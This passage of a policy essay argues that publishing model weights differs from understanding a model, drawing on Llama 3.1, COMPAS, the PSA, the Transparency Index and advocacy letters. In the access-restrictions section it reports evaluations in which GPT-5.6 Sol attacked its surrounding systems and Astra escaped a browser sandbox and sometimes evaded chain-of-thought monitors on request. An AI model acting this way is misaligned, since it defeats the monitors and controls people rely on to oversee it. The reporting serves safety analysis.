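When describing access, "black box" refers to a limit on what a tester may see. The term can also mean a model that nobody understands, and in that sense Astra is still largely a black box even to OpenAI, which has white-box access to it.

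### Weights that few people can run

Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, but most people could not use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability, which a developer provides by releasing a component, from access, which also requires the means to use it. They sort those means into resourcing, technical usability and utility.

Resourcing covers hardware and money. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the original precision of two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Loading the model takes 11 of these chips, and maximum-length prompts need the memory of a twelfth, so the total is about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Rounding the weights to one byte each reduces this to eight chips and $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight chips of a more expensive kind,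 for about $256,000.

Changing the model costs more than running it. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would require about 41 H100s and cost just over $1 million at the same price. Cheaper fine-tuning methods exist, but they can perform worse.

Researchers can get around the hardware problem, but they may give something up by doing so. Several companies host open-weight models and charge for answers by the token, but the buyer may get no more access than a customer of a closed model. DeepSeek's small "distilled" models, trained to imitate a larger one, can run on a personal computer. But their weights are different, so an explanation of how a small model works may not hold for the large one. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by studying the large models through the National Deep Inference Fabric.

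Technical usability depends on skills and software. People with no technical training can use a closed model through ChatGPT but can do little with an open-weight model that has no interface. Utility is whether a model suits what someone wants to do. Solaiman and colleagues list eight languages for Llama 3.1 and dozens for DeepSeek v3. Thin documentation can also make a model less useful for research, even if its weights are public.

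The same distinction, between what is available and what is practical to use, exists outside computing. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) compares 98 concepts of openness from across the academic literature. In open surgery, the surgeon must be able to reach the organs through an incision. Open-source intelligence only has to come from public sources, even ones that the major search engines do not find. Published weights can be open in this second sense, available to everyone but practical for few to use.

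### Why developers restrict access

Developers have several reasons for restricting access, and one restriction can serve more than one of them.

OpenAI says it limits Astra's cyber functions mainly to prevent misuse, and its evidence is what the model did in tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra found and used two other flaws that were previously unknown. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's threshold for "critical" capability also concerns what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so the company could apply it without knowing how Astra does this.

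Theft is a concern because a thief with the weights escapes vetting, monitoring and payment, and can then train away the model's refusals. The thief, like the developer, can run the weights without understanding them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of its systems and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, among the company's precautions. Customers can also loosely copy a model by training a new one on its answers, and Shevlane suggests limiting this with quotas on queries.

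Trade secrets mostly concern other components, which relate to how a company made its model. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding training code and settings, and mentions consent and privacy as reasons for withholding training data. Even developers of open-weight models often withhold these parts. A rival that obtained Meta's training code and data might build something like Llama, but would understand it no better than Meta does.

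Revenue is harder to separate from safety. A developer that keeps its weights can charge for every token, and Shevlane notes that both commercial motives and fear of misuse led OpenAI to offer GPT-3 through an API. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, so the defenders it vets for safety reasons are also a market. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Restrictions that cost the company money can help tell the motives apart. The wish for revenue explains why OpenAI keeps Astra's weights, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI refuses requests from paying customers. Anthropic accepted a similar cost with Fable 5. It admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests,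 although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Other restrictions come from security duties, which a government may impose or a company may take on itself. In June, a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and Anthropic is coordinating with the government on which organizations may use Mythos 5.1 next. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to strengthen its safeguards before releasing Astra.

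All of these reasons would still apply if researchers published a complete explanation of Astra. The model could still write exploits, its weights would still be worth stealing, and OpenAI would still want to keep its training methods secret and charge for tokens. The explanation might even strengthen the case for restrictions by showing attackers how to disable the model's refusals.

OpenAI's worry that Astra itself might take harmful actions without authorization is the closest to an exception, because a good enough explanation of the model could show whether it would. But OpenAI relied on behaviour here too. It gave models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain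 of thought, but found that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. The company concluded that it was important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought, and it released Astra the same day.

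## Four inferences between access and understanding, tested on cases

OpenAI's reasons for restricting Astra had little to do with how well anyone understood it. But in public debate, people often infer how well a model is understood from facts about access to it, or the reverse. Each of the four arguments below combines a stated premise, which may well be true, with one that people usually leave out.

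| Stated premise | Unstated premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are public. | Anyone who can read a model's weights knows how it works. | We know how the model works. |
| The model is closed. | Nobody can understand a model unless its weights are public. | Nobody understands the model. |
| We do not understand the model. | Open access is too dangerous for anything we do not understand. | Access must be restricted. |
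| We understand the model. | Ignorance was the only reason to restrict access. | The restrictions can go. |

In every row the conclusion follows if both premises are true, and in every row the unstated premise is false as a general rule.

### A case for each combination

Two properties are logically independent if something can have both, either one without the other, or neither. Access and understanding come in degrees, but a rough yes or no for each is enough to find a real case of every combination.

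| | Someone can explain how it works | Nobody can fully explain how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can inspect it | Public Safety Assessment | Llama 3.1 405B |
| The public cannot inspect it | COMPAS, probably | GPT-6 Astra |

Knowing how to do a model's calculation doesn't imply permission to do it, even when the model is simple. One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine factors, such as age at arrest and earlier convictions. Four of them determine the score for failing to appear in court: a pending charge, any prior conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and missed hearings before that. Each factor adds points, and a table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's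 *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the factors and their weights, and Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs* refers anyone who asks about the algorithm to that list. A clerk could therefore work out a score by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) strictly prohibits this to avoid mistakes.

COMPAS is a set of assessments that American courts use to estimate, among other things, whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the algorithm as a trade secret. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. She classes COMPAS as proprietary but not too complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the algorithm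 if the company published it. A Northpointe director gave a similar impression when he said in the ABA Journal's *Risk-assessment algorithms challenged in bail, sentencing and parole decisions* that there was "no secret sauce" to it.

COMPAS is marked "probably" in the table because outsiders cannot confirm that it is simple. The cell would not be empty without COMPAS, because the three-line exclusive-or network described earlier would belong there if its owner kept the six weights secret. Access and understanding are therefore logically independent.

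Llama 3.1 405B refutes the first argument in the list, and COMPAS (or the network in the safe) refutes the argument that a closed model must be a mystery. The other two arguments are harder to test with cases because they are about what people should do. Someone who thinks that access to poorly understood models must be restricted already knows that Llama is public, and may consider its release a mistake.

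Rudin's "either … or" is useful because the two kinds of black box create different problems. Outsiders know which variables a complicated but public model uses and what form it takes, but they may not even be able to query a simple proprietary one. She also thinks secrecy can cause complexity. Customers could easily reverse-engineer a very short secret formula, so a company that sells one has a reason to make it longer.

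### "The weights are public, so we know how the model works"

For a small enough model this argument is sound. Rudin gives the example of a score that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five items. A person gets a point for being 18 to 24, a point for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and up to two more for prior arrests, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The percentages printed with the score match this formula:

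risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old with none scores −1, a risk of 11.9%. Anyone who has read the five items can explain why the two differ and predict the effect of deleting an item.

A computer chose those points by solving a hard optimization problem, but people can understand the finished score without following that process. The same is true of the PSA, whose points come from the odds ratios of a logistic regression, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). People can understand a finished model if it is short and each part has a plain meaning. Publishing a model does not make it short or give its parts a plain meaning. Lipton adds that a model's type does not guarantee that people can understand it, because a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

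If OpenAI put Astra's weights online, outsiders would immediately learn the model's size and how its layers fit together. For a credit-scoring model, a list of the inputs would also be valuable, since it might reveal that the lender uses postcodes, but everybody already knows that a language model's inputs are tokens. Nobody would yet be able to explain an answer that they could not explain before, and OpenAI's own staff would have learned nothing about the model.

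If Northpointe did the same with COMPAS, the result would be very different. Researchers have argued for years about how the score depends on age, and they could settle that by reading the formula. A defendant with the formula and a copy of his answers could quickly recalculate his own score.

Publishing Astra's weights would change who can investigate the model. By the next morning, people with no connection to OpenAI could be recording activations, training probes and running interventions. The corrected argument is that the weights are public, so anyone with enough skill and hardware can try to find out how the model works and check what other people claim about it.

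That is less than the original conclusion but still worth a lot. The debate about COMPAS is a good example, although the public material there was an analysis of the model, and the model itself was secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias and published the data and code behind its investigation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, used the data to argue that the analysis had a basic flaw. In a later reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they wrote that they could find the flaw only because ProPublica had released its data and code. Even then, finding it took them two years and a good deal of statistical work.

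### "The model is closed, so nobody understands it"

People inside a company can understand a model that the company keeps secret. Northpointe's programmers presumably know its formula. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses "spider" as an intermediate step in reaching "8", even though nobody outside the company had the weights. Northpointe claims that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process.

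Whether a closed model is understood therefore depends on whom one asks. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after considering a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, and Loomis argued that using the report violated his right to due process. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him 7–0. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court held that judges may consider the scores if they observe certain limitations and cautions. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and the court turned it down over her dissent.

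The company knew how the score was calculated and its customers were supposed to know, but the judges who had to rule on the tool did not. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out how strange this is. The court relied on judges being able to disregard the score, but a judge who does not know how it is calculated is no better placed to do that than the defence. For example, a judge who does not know how many points a defendant's age contributed will find it hard to say how far a new drug treatment programme should lower the total.

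The repaired argument is that because the model is closed, outsiders cannot establish for themselves how it works and have to rely on the developer's account. This seems to me the strongest of the repaired arguments, and COMPAS is the best evidence for it.

### What COMPAS computes

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violent-crime score, where each w stands for an unpublished weight:

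score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Rudin and colleagues tested the formula with records from Broward County, Florida. Only its two age terms can lower the score, so people whose first arrest is the current one, and who have the lowest possible value on everything else, should have the lowest score for their age. On a plot of everyone's score against age, these people form the bottom edge of the points. If the formula is right, that edge should be a straight line.

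In the Florida data, the relationship between age and score was a curve. The general score fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, but by only 0.021 per year after 50. The violent-crime score fell faster, by 0.205 per year up to about age 22 and by 0.025 per year after 48.

ProPublica found that Black defendants got higher scores even after it controlled for criminal history, sex and age, but its analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age. If the true effect is a curve, and Black and white defendants differ in age, the analysis can wrongly attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, beyond race's links with age and criminal history, but they do not claim to have shown that it doesn't.

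Their reconstruction has weak points. They fitted each of the two curves to about 100 people, and they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use that feed into the scores. They had to assume that enough people at each age also had the lowest values on those answers. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe replied that the formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the company transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that age does enter non-linearly, and objected that the supposedly informal description was an equation. Their argument is stronger, because readers can easily see that a formula with every weight left blank is incomplete, but they have no way to tell that "age" means something other than age.

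Even the number of inputs is disputed. Critics often say 137, the number of items on the questionnaire. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk assessment has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items serve to identify a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues later wrote that the violent-crime score uses up to 26 of the 137. Much of the gap between six and 26 comes from how inputs are counted, because three of the five terms in the formula are summaries of those 26 items. Outsiders still cannot resolve the difference between the formula's five terms and the six inputs Equivant claims.

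By 2020 the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, according to Rudin and colleagues. A patent would let anyone read the formula while the company kept control over who could use it.

### Checking an explanation without the weights

Now suppose that a developer publishes a full explanation of a language model but keeps the weights locked up. Who could check it?

Customers could test the explanation's predictions on new inputs, with as many prompts as they can pay for. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation, as the curved edge counted against Northpointe's formula. But customers cannot alter the parts the explanation describes, and telling the two exclusive-or networks apart required that kind of change. Outsiders who see only outputs can show that an explanation is wrong, but they cannot confirm that it describes the right mechanism.

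Someone who gets an explanation of a single decision is in a worse position, because the explanation may be a lie. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn a customer away and lie about the reason. The paper proves that a single explanation cannot prevent such lies, by constructing an attack that hides the discriminatory features from the user.

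Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the lender tells her that it requires an income of $40,000 and she earns $35,000. The income rule sounds legitimate and fits her case, but it had nothing to do with the decision. She could expose the lie by finding someone in a better postcode who got a loan on $30,000, but not from her rejection letter alone. Le Merrer and Trédan say that their result undermines remote explainability in general. That claim is too broad, because their proof covers only single explanations, and a lender that lies to thousands of applicants has to keep its explanations consistent. Lipton had already listed as an open question how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

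Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the model any more. This is plainly right for a points-based score, because a company that fully explained the score would have disclosed the whole model and could no longer restrict access to it.

An explanation of a language model would have to leave a lot out to be short enough to read. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That seems too strict, because how accurate an explanation must be depends on what people want to know. Someone studying how the model usually answers questions about animals could tolerate a 10% error rate, but the same explanation would be useless to someone looking for a backdoor, which might affect only the cases the explanation gets wrong.

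Only the developer's own staff, and anyone the developer or a court lets in, could check the explanation properly. Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), describes how this can work without publication, with auditors reviewing code under non-disclosure agreements and regulators receiving detailed validation studies. The auditors would also have to confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditors, which is usually better than trusting the seller.

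### "We do not understand it, so access must be restricted"

Lack of understanding is not enough to make a model dangerous. Nobody has fully explained GPT-2, and the whole model has been public since 2019. Its abilities are so modest by current standards that withdrawing it, if that were possible, would protect hardly anyone. Rudin and colleagues call the human decision-maker a black box, and courts deal with this through written reasons and appeals.

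"Access" is also ambiguous here, because it can mean permission to use a model or permission to examine it. Cofone reports on nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that nine in ten denials were wrong. The appeal results were still enough to justify an investigation, and people could see them without understanding the model.

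The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it to produce internal documents in March 2026. Organizations in this position often argue that their system is too complex. Cofone answers that a system can be scrutinized even if it is hard to explain fully. If nobody understands a model, that may be a reason to keep it away from patients, but it is also a reason to let more people examine it.

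The repaired argument depends on a premise about capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would bring benefits worth 5 units, and that the chance of some disastrous hidden behaviour is between 0.1% and 1%, and nobody can narrow it down. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, the expected loss is between 1 and 10, so the release could be a good idea or a bad mistake. If a weaker model could do only 100 units of damage, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 1, and the release is worthwhile across that range. People are equally ignorant in both cases, but their ignorance affects the decision only for the more capable model.

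Caution is even more reasonable when a decision is irreversible. A developer that holds back weights today can publish them next year, but it cannot recall them once people have copied them. The stronger argument is therefore that the developer should hold back the weights for now because the model is very capable, nobody can rule out that it will do serious harm, and a release could not be undone. This argument no longer applies if someone learns enough about the model. A developer that relies on it while refusing to let outside researchers study the model is helping to prolong the uncertainty it uses to justify the restriction.

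Rudin proposes that governments could forbid black boxes for decisions such as bail and parole wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes is good in criminal justice. On the Florida data, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She concedes that if governments applied the rule too broadly, companies might stay away from areas where machine learning could help. The rule would not restrict language models used for open-ended work, because no interpretable model can yet do the same job.

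### "Once we understand it, restrictions can go"

Sometimes an explanation is the reason for a restriction. Lipton describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave lower risks to those who also had asthma. Researchers understood that this was because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. The model had learned a real pattern, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients lower priority. Someone who did not understand the model might have let the hospital use it.

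Access to a well-understood model can also need restricting, to keep the people it scores from gaming it. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no more likely to repay. Cofone doubts that such gaming justifies much secrecy. It works only if people can change the factor, if changing it takes little effort or money, and if the change does not make them a better risk, and he thinks these conditions rarely all hold. Rudin suspects that a system people can game was badly designed.

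The credit-limit trick meets all three of Cofone's conditions, so the worry is justified. But years of payment history do not meet them, because people improve that record by paying their bills. A lender could therefore justify keeping at most a few factors secret, and it might do better to replace them.

For dangerous capabilities, understanding may make no difference. Chemists know very well why nitroglycerin explodes, and they still lock it up.

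Understanding a model can still justify lifting particular restrictions. If a government banned a model only because nobody could rule out a backdoor, and researchers then produced an explanation that did rule one out, the government should lift the ban. Senator Cotton's concern about Chinese models is of this kind, but the House committees' worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers would remain whatever researchers discovered about the weights.

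The government would also need to know that the explanation was correct, and it could hardly rely on the developer's assurance. Independent researchers would have to run the interventions, either with the weights or on a system that allowed the same experiments. They could start at once if the weights were open, but the developer of a closed model would first have to give them access. At least a few outsiders would therefore need deep access to a closed model before anyone could use the explanation to justify wider access.

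## Why policy language treats open and understandable as the same thing

Publishing a model's weights does not explain how the model works. Most people would accept this if it were pointed out, yet lawmakers, investors and companies often write as though it were false. Some of them benefit from the confusion, but much of it comes from using the same words for openness and understandability, and from thinking of AI models as ordinary software.

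### One word, several meanings

*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) separates three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm reached a decision. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. The people looking at it may lack the technical skills to read it. Or nobody may be able to follow it, because of the way machine learning works and the scale it needs to be useful. The paper was about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinction fits language models just as well.

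Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant and she wants to know why. If the bank used a secret table of points, a court could order the bank to disclose it. If the table is public but she can't make sense of it, a friend who knows some statistics could explain it. If the bank used a language model with published weights, the court would have nothing left to order the bank to disclose, and her friend couldn't explain the decision either. Only research on the model would help. Representative Beyer's bill makes the mistake of prescribing disclosure for a problem that comes mostly from scale and complexity.

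The applicant may not notice any difference between these cases. *How the machine 'thinks'* calls algorithms opaque when the people who receive their decisions rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" the decisions came about. *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, a philosophy paper, quotes this definition but says that in a sense deep networks "are not opaque at all". Both uses are defensible, because a rejected applicant has no idea why a downloadable model turned her down, even though anyone with the hardware can print out every number in it.

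"Transparency" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean access to a model (transparency of access), an understanding of how it works (transparency of mechanism), or **disclosure**, where the developer publishes information about the model, such as its training data, tests or safety policies.

Both meanings almost always applied together in the settings where governments first used the word. A resident who gets the minutes of a council meeting can read the council's reasons in them, because somebody wrote the minutes in ordinary language. Freedom-of-information laws grew up around documents like this. People naturally expect the same benefit from access to a file of weights, even though nobody wrote the weights to inform a reader.

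The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) shows how easily the two meanings get confused. Its glossary defines a model card as a short document that covers a model's development and proper use as well as "how a model works". Model cards usually list details such as intended uses and test scores. One page later, the committee notes that the way a model arrives at an answer is typically called a "black box", because people cannot always trace how it uses a particular input. If that is right, a developer cannot explain "how a model works" in a short document, at least in the sense most readers would expect.

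### What the Transparency Index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses "transparency" for public access to information and "openness" for public access to at least a model's weights, and notes that people sometimes use the two words interchangeably. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the index's results, cautions against assuming that a developer that releases its weights will also be open about its practices.

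The index scores 13 companies on their flagship models, with one point for each of 100 items of information the company discloses. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens as a result. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, then settled the rest by discussion. The companies could dispute their scores before publication.

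Releasing the weights directly earns a company one point. No item measures whether anyone can explain how the model produces its outputs, so a company could score 100 without understanding this at all.

| Company | Flagship model | Public weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 |
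| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

Writer doesn't let outsiders download its model, but it has disclosed how much computing power, energy and water it used for training, and that the model cost about $7–8 million. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek scored zero for information about how people use the model, what impact it has had and how the company monitors it after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, likewise singles out DeepSeek and Alibaba for scoring poorly "despite releasing open-weight models".

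The five open developers average 50, against 35 for the eight closed ones, but much of that gap is due to IBM. Without it, the open average falls to 39. The open developers' median is lower, at 32 against 37. With so few companies, these figures are weak evidence about open developers in general.

Who a company sells to seems to matter more than whether it releases its model's weights. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, and the other nine average 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safety tests, which consumers rarely ask about.

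Published weights do reveal some facts, such as a model's size. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 75% on basic information about the model, while OpenAI and Google scored zero. Wan and colleagues complain that typical documentation from developers like these leaves much of the model "as a blackbox". Here the phrase means that the developer hasn't published the information, which OpenAI could do in a paragraph of text. The phrase can also mean that a tester has a limited view of the model, or that nobody understands its mechanism.

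The scores also reflect how much effort a company put into reporting. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so the researchers compiled theirs from public documents, and companies that wrote their own tended to do better. That can't explain Meta's score, because Meta submitted a report. Meta scored 60 a year earlier, but 55 of the 100 items were new in 2025, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Meta had also not published a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

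### Source code is written to be read

Policymakers took much of their vocabulary for AI models from software. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened one hearing by saying it would explore "open versus closed-source models", according to its transcript. In a UK Parliament transcript of another hearing, a witness said that "not all our model checkpoints are currently open source", although checkpoints are saved weights and contain no source code.

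Source code is the text that a programmer writes. Here is a program for exclusive-or, which the three-line network described earlier also computes:

exactly_one = (x1 != x2)

The sign "!=" means "is not equal to", and the name on the left shows the program's purpose. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network does the same job with the weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2 and the constant −1. A programmer who wants the opposite result can see at once that "!=" has to become "==", but with the seven numbers would first have to work out what the network does.

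Programmers choose helpful names and add comments in source code because their colleagues will have to maintain it. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into machine code, which computers can run but few people can read. A software company with secrets to protect sells the machine code and keeps the source code private, so "open source" came to mean publishing the readable version.

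Weights look more like machine code than source code, but even this comparison overstates how understandable they are. Machine code was produced from a source text that somebody understood. Training sets a language model's weights without any such text, so a developer that publishes everything it has still cannot publish a readable original.

The analogy with software partly holds. Open-source licences traditionally let people run, study, change and share a program. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it, and can share it if the licence permits. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which works directly on the weights, and few people would retrain a large model from scratch even if they had the data. Some licences define source code as the preferred form for making changes, and by that definition weights arguably count as source code. The analogy is weaker for studying, because people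 study a program mainly by reading its code but have to study a model by experiment.

The difference between open source code and open model weights matters most for security. One traditional argument for open source is that many people will read the code, and someone who finds a flaw can point to the faulty line. People who find a dangerous behaviour in an open-weight model can share the prompt that produces it, but they usually can't point to the weights responsible. If the model has a backdoor and nobody has tried the secret input that triggers it, reading the weights won't reveal the backdoor.

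The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), which advocacy groups wrote for a consultation by a US Commerce Department agency, draws on both traditions. Its notes cite the benefits of an open-source security monitoring platform and of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software frameworks for building models. All three consist of code that people wrote and others can read. The letter makes a more careful claim about models, quoting Casper and colleagues' view that white-box access lets an auditor "more thoroughly interpret models". On this view, auditors still have to interpret the model, and access helps them do it better.

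Other advocates were less careful. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023) supported a letter to President Biden that warned against restrictions on open-source AI. McNamara listed transparency and security among the letter's concerns. In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem.

### The problem that had been "resolved"

The firm argued in the letter that safety advocates often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of "open-source code models". It did not say which advancements. Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. The firm made the same claim in written evidence to the Lords committee, and Martin Casado,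 one of its general partners, made it at a bipartisan forum in the US Senate.

The phrase "open-source code models" suggests why the letter declared the black-box problem solved. That problem was the weakest point in the analogy with software. If outsiders could read a model the way they read code, publishing it would be a safety measure, because they would find its flaws. If they can't, publishing it still lets them run tests and do research, but nobody can promise what they will find.

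In his reply, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also ruled out an innocent misreading of the research. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people do not understand how neural networks work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar admissions, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

All of these people work for companies that keep their best models closed, so a sceptic might suspect them of wanting to make open models sound dangerous. But people on the other side made concessions too. Casado was the partner who conceded the point when pressed. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". *If Anyone Builds It*, which has its own cause to promote, says that to its authors' knowledge, neither the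 firm nor any signatory ever corrected the record with either government.

Carmack signed because he cared about keeping AI development open, and he hardly noticed a sentence about whether anyone understands the models. Other signatories may have done the same. To people who think of a model as a kind of program, "anyone can inspect it" and "we know what is in it" sound like the same reassurance.

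The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee cited the firm's evidence on the danger of losing commercial advantage to states that do not share British values, but continued to describe the models as black boxes. In its summary, it credited open models with "greater access and competition" and warned that dangerous capabilities might spread uncontrollably. These are sensible arguments for and against openness, and neither depends on whether anyone understands the models.

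Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had better arguments in the same evidence, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*. The firm points out that open source frees academics from the restrictions of proprietary platforms and commercial licences. It also notes that developing a large language model takes substantial computing resources. A university that can't afford to train such a model can still study one that somebody else has published.

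This argument is sound, and it is stronger if the black-box problem is unsolved. If recent advances had solved it, academics would have much less left to discover in what the firm calls their "unbounded laboratory". The firm's case would have been more consistent if it had told the committee that nobody understands these models and that more people should therefore be able to study them.

The firm also had a financial interest. It invests in start-ups, many of which would rather build on a free model than pay a larger company by the token. Ben Horowitz, one of its founders, complained in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that parts of Biden's executive order on AI, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He meant that established companies were using regulation to protect themselves. The firm acknowledged its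 own business motive in its description of *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), a podcast episode in which Casado and two colleagues discussed the politics of AI. The description called open-source AI "not just ideology, but business strategy".

The firm is one of many with money at stake. It also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter that bases much of its case on competition and American technological leadership. According to The State of AI, a news site, the other signatories include the chipmaker Nvidia, which can sell hardware to anyone who runs a downloaded model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, did not sign. Both groups are arguing for what suits them, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make either group wrong.

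In later recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan, a16z praised open-source models for "reducing barriers to entry and providing transparency". This is much harder to refute than the statement that the black-box problem had been resolved, because publishing a model's weights does let people inspect them. But a reader who takes "transparency" to mean that people understand the models will still wrongly believe that the problem has been resolved.

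### Published weights and published reports in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar ambiguity. Under recital 102, general-purpose models with a free and open-source licence count as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness" if their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. These conditions cover access and some disclosure, but a model can meet them without anyone understanding it.

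Recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone by themselves, but Article 53 gives this one practical consequences. It exempts developers who meet those conditions from preparing two sets of technical documentation, one for regulators and one for companies that build products on the model. The documentation for regulators must cover how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, which nobody can recover from the weights.

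A company that builds on an open-weight model can make up for some of this by running its own tests, but a regulator can't use such tests to learn what the developer found before release. The low scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba suggest that developers of open models will not always volunteer that information.

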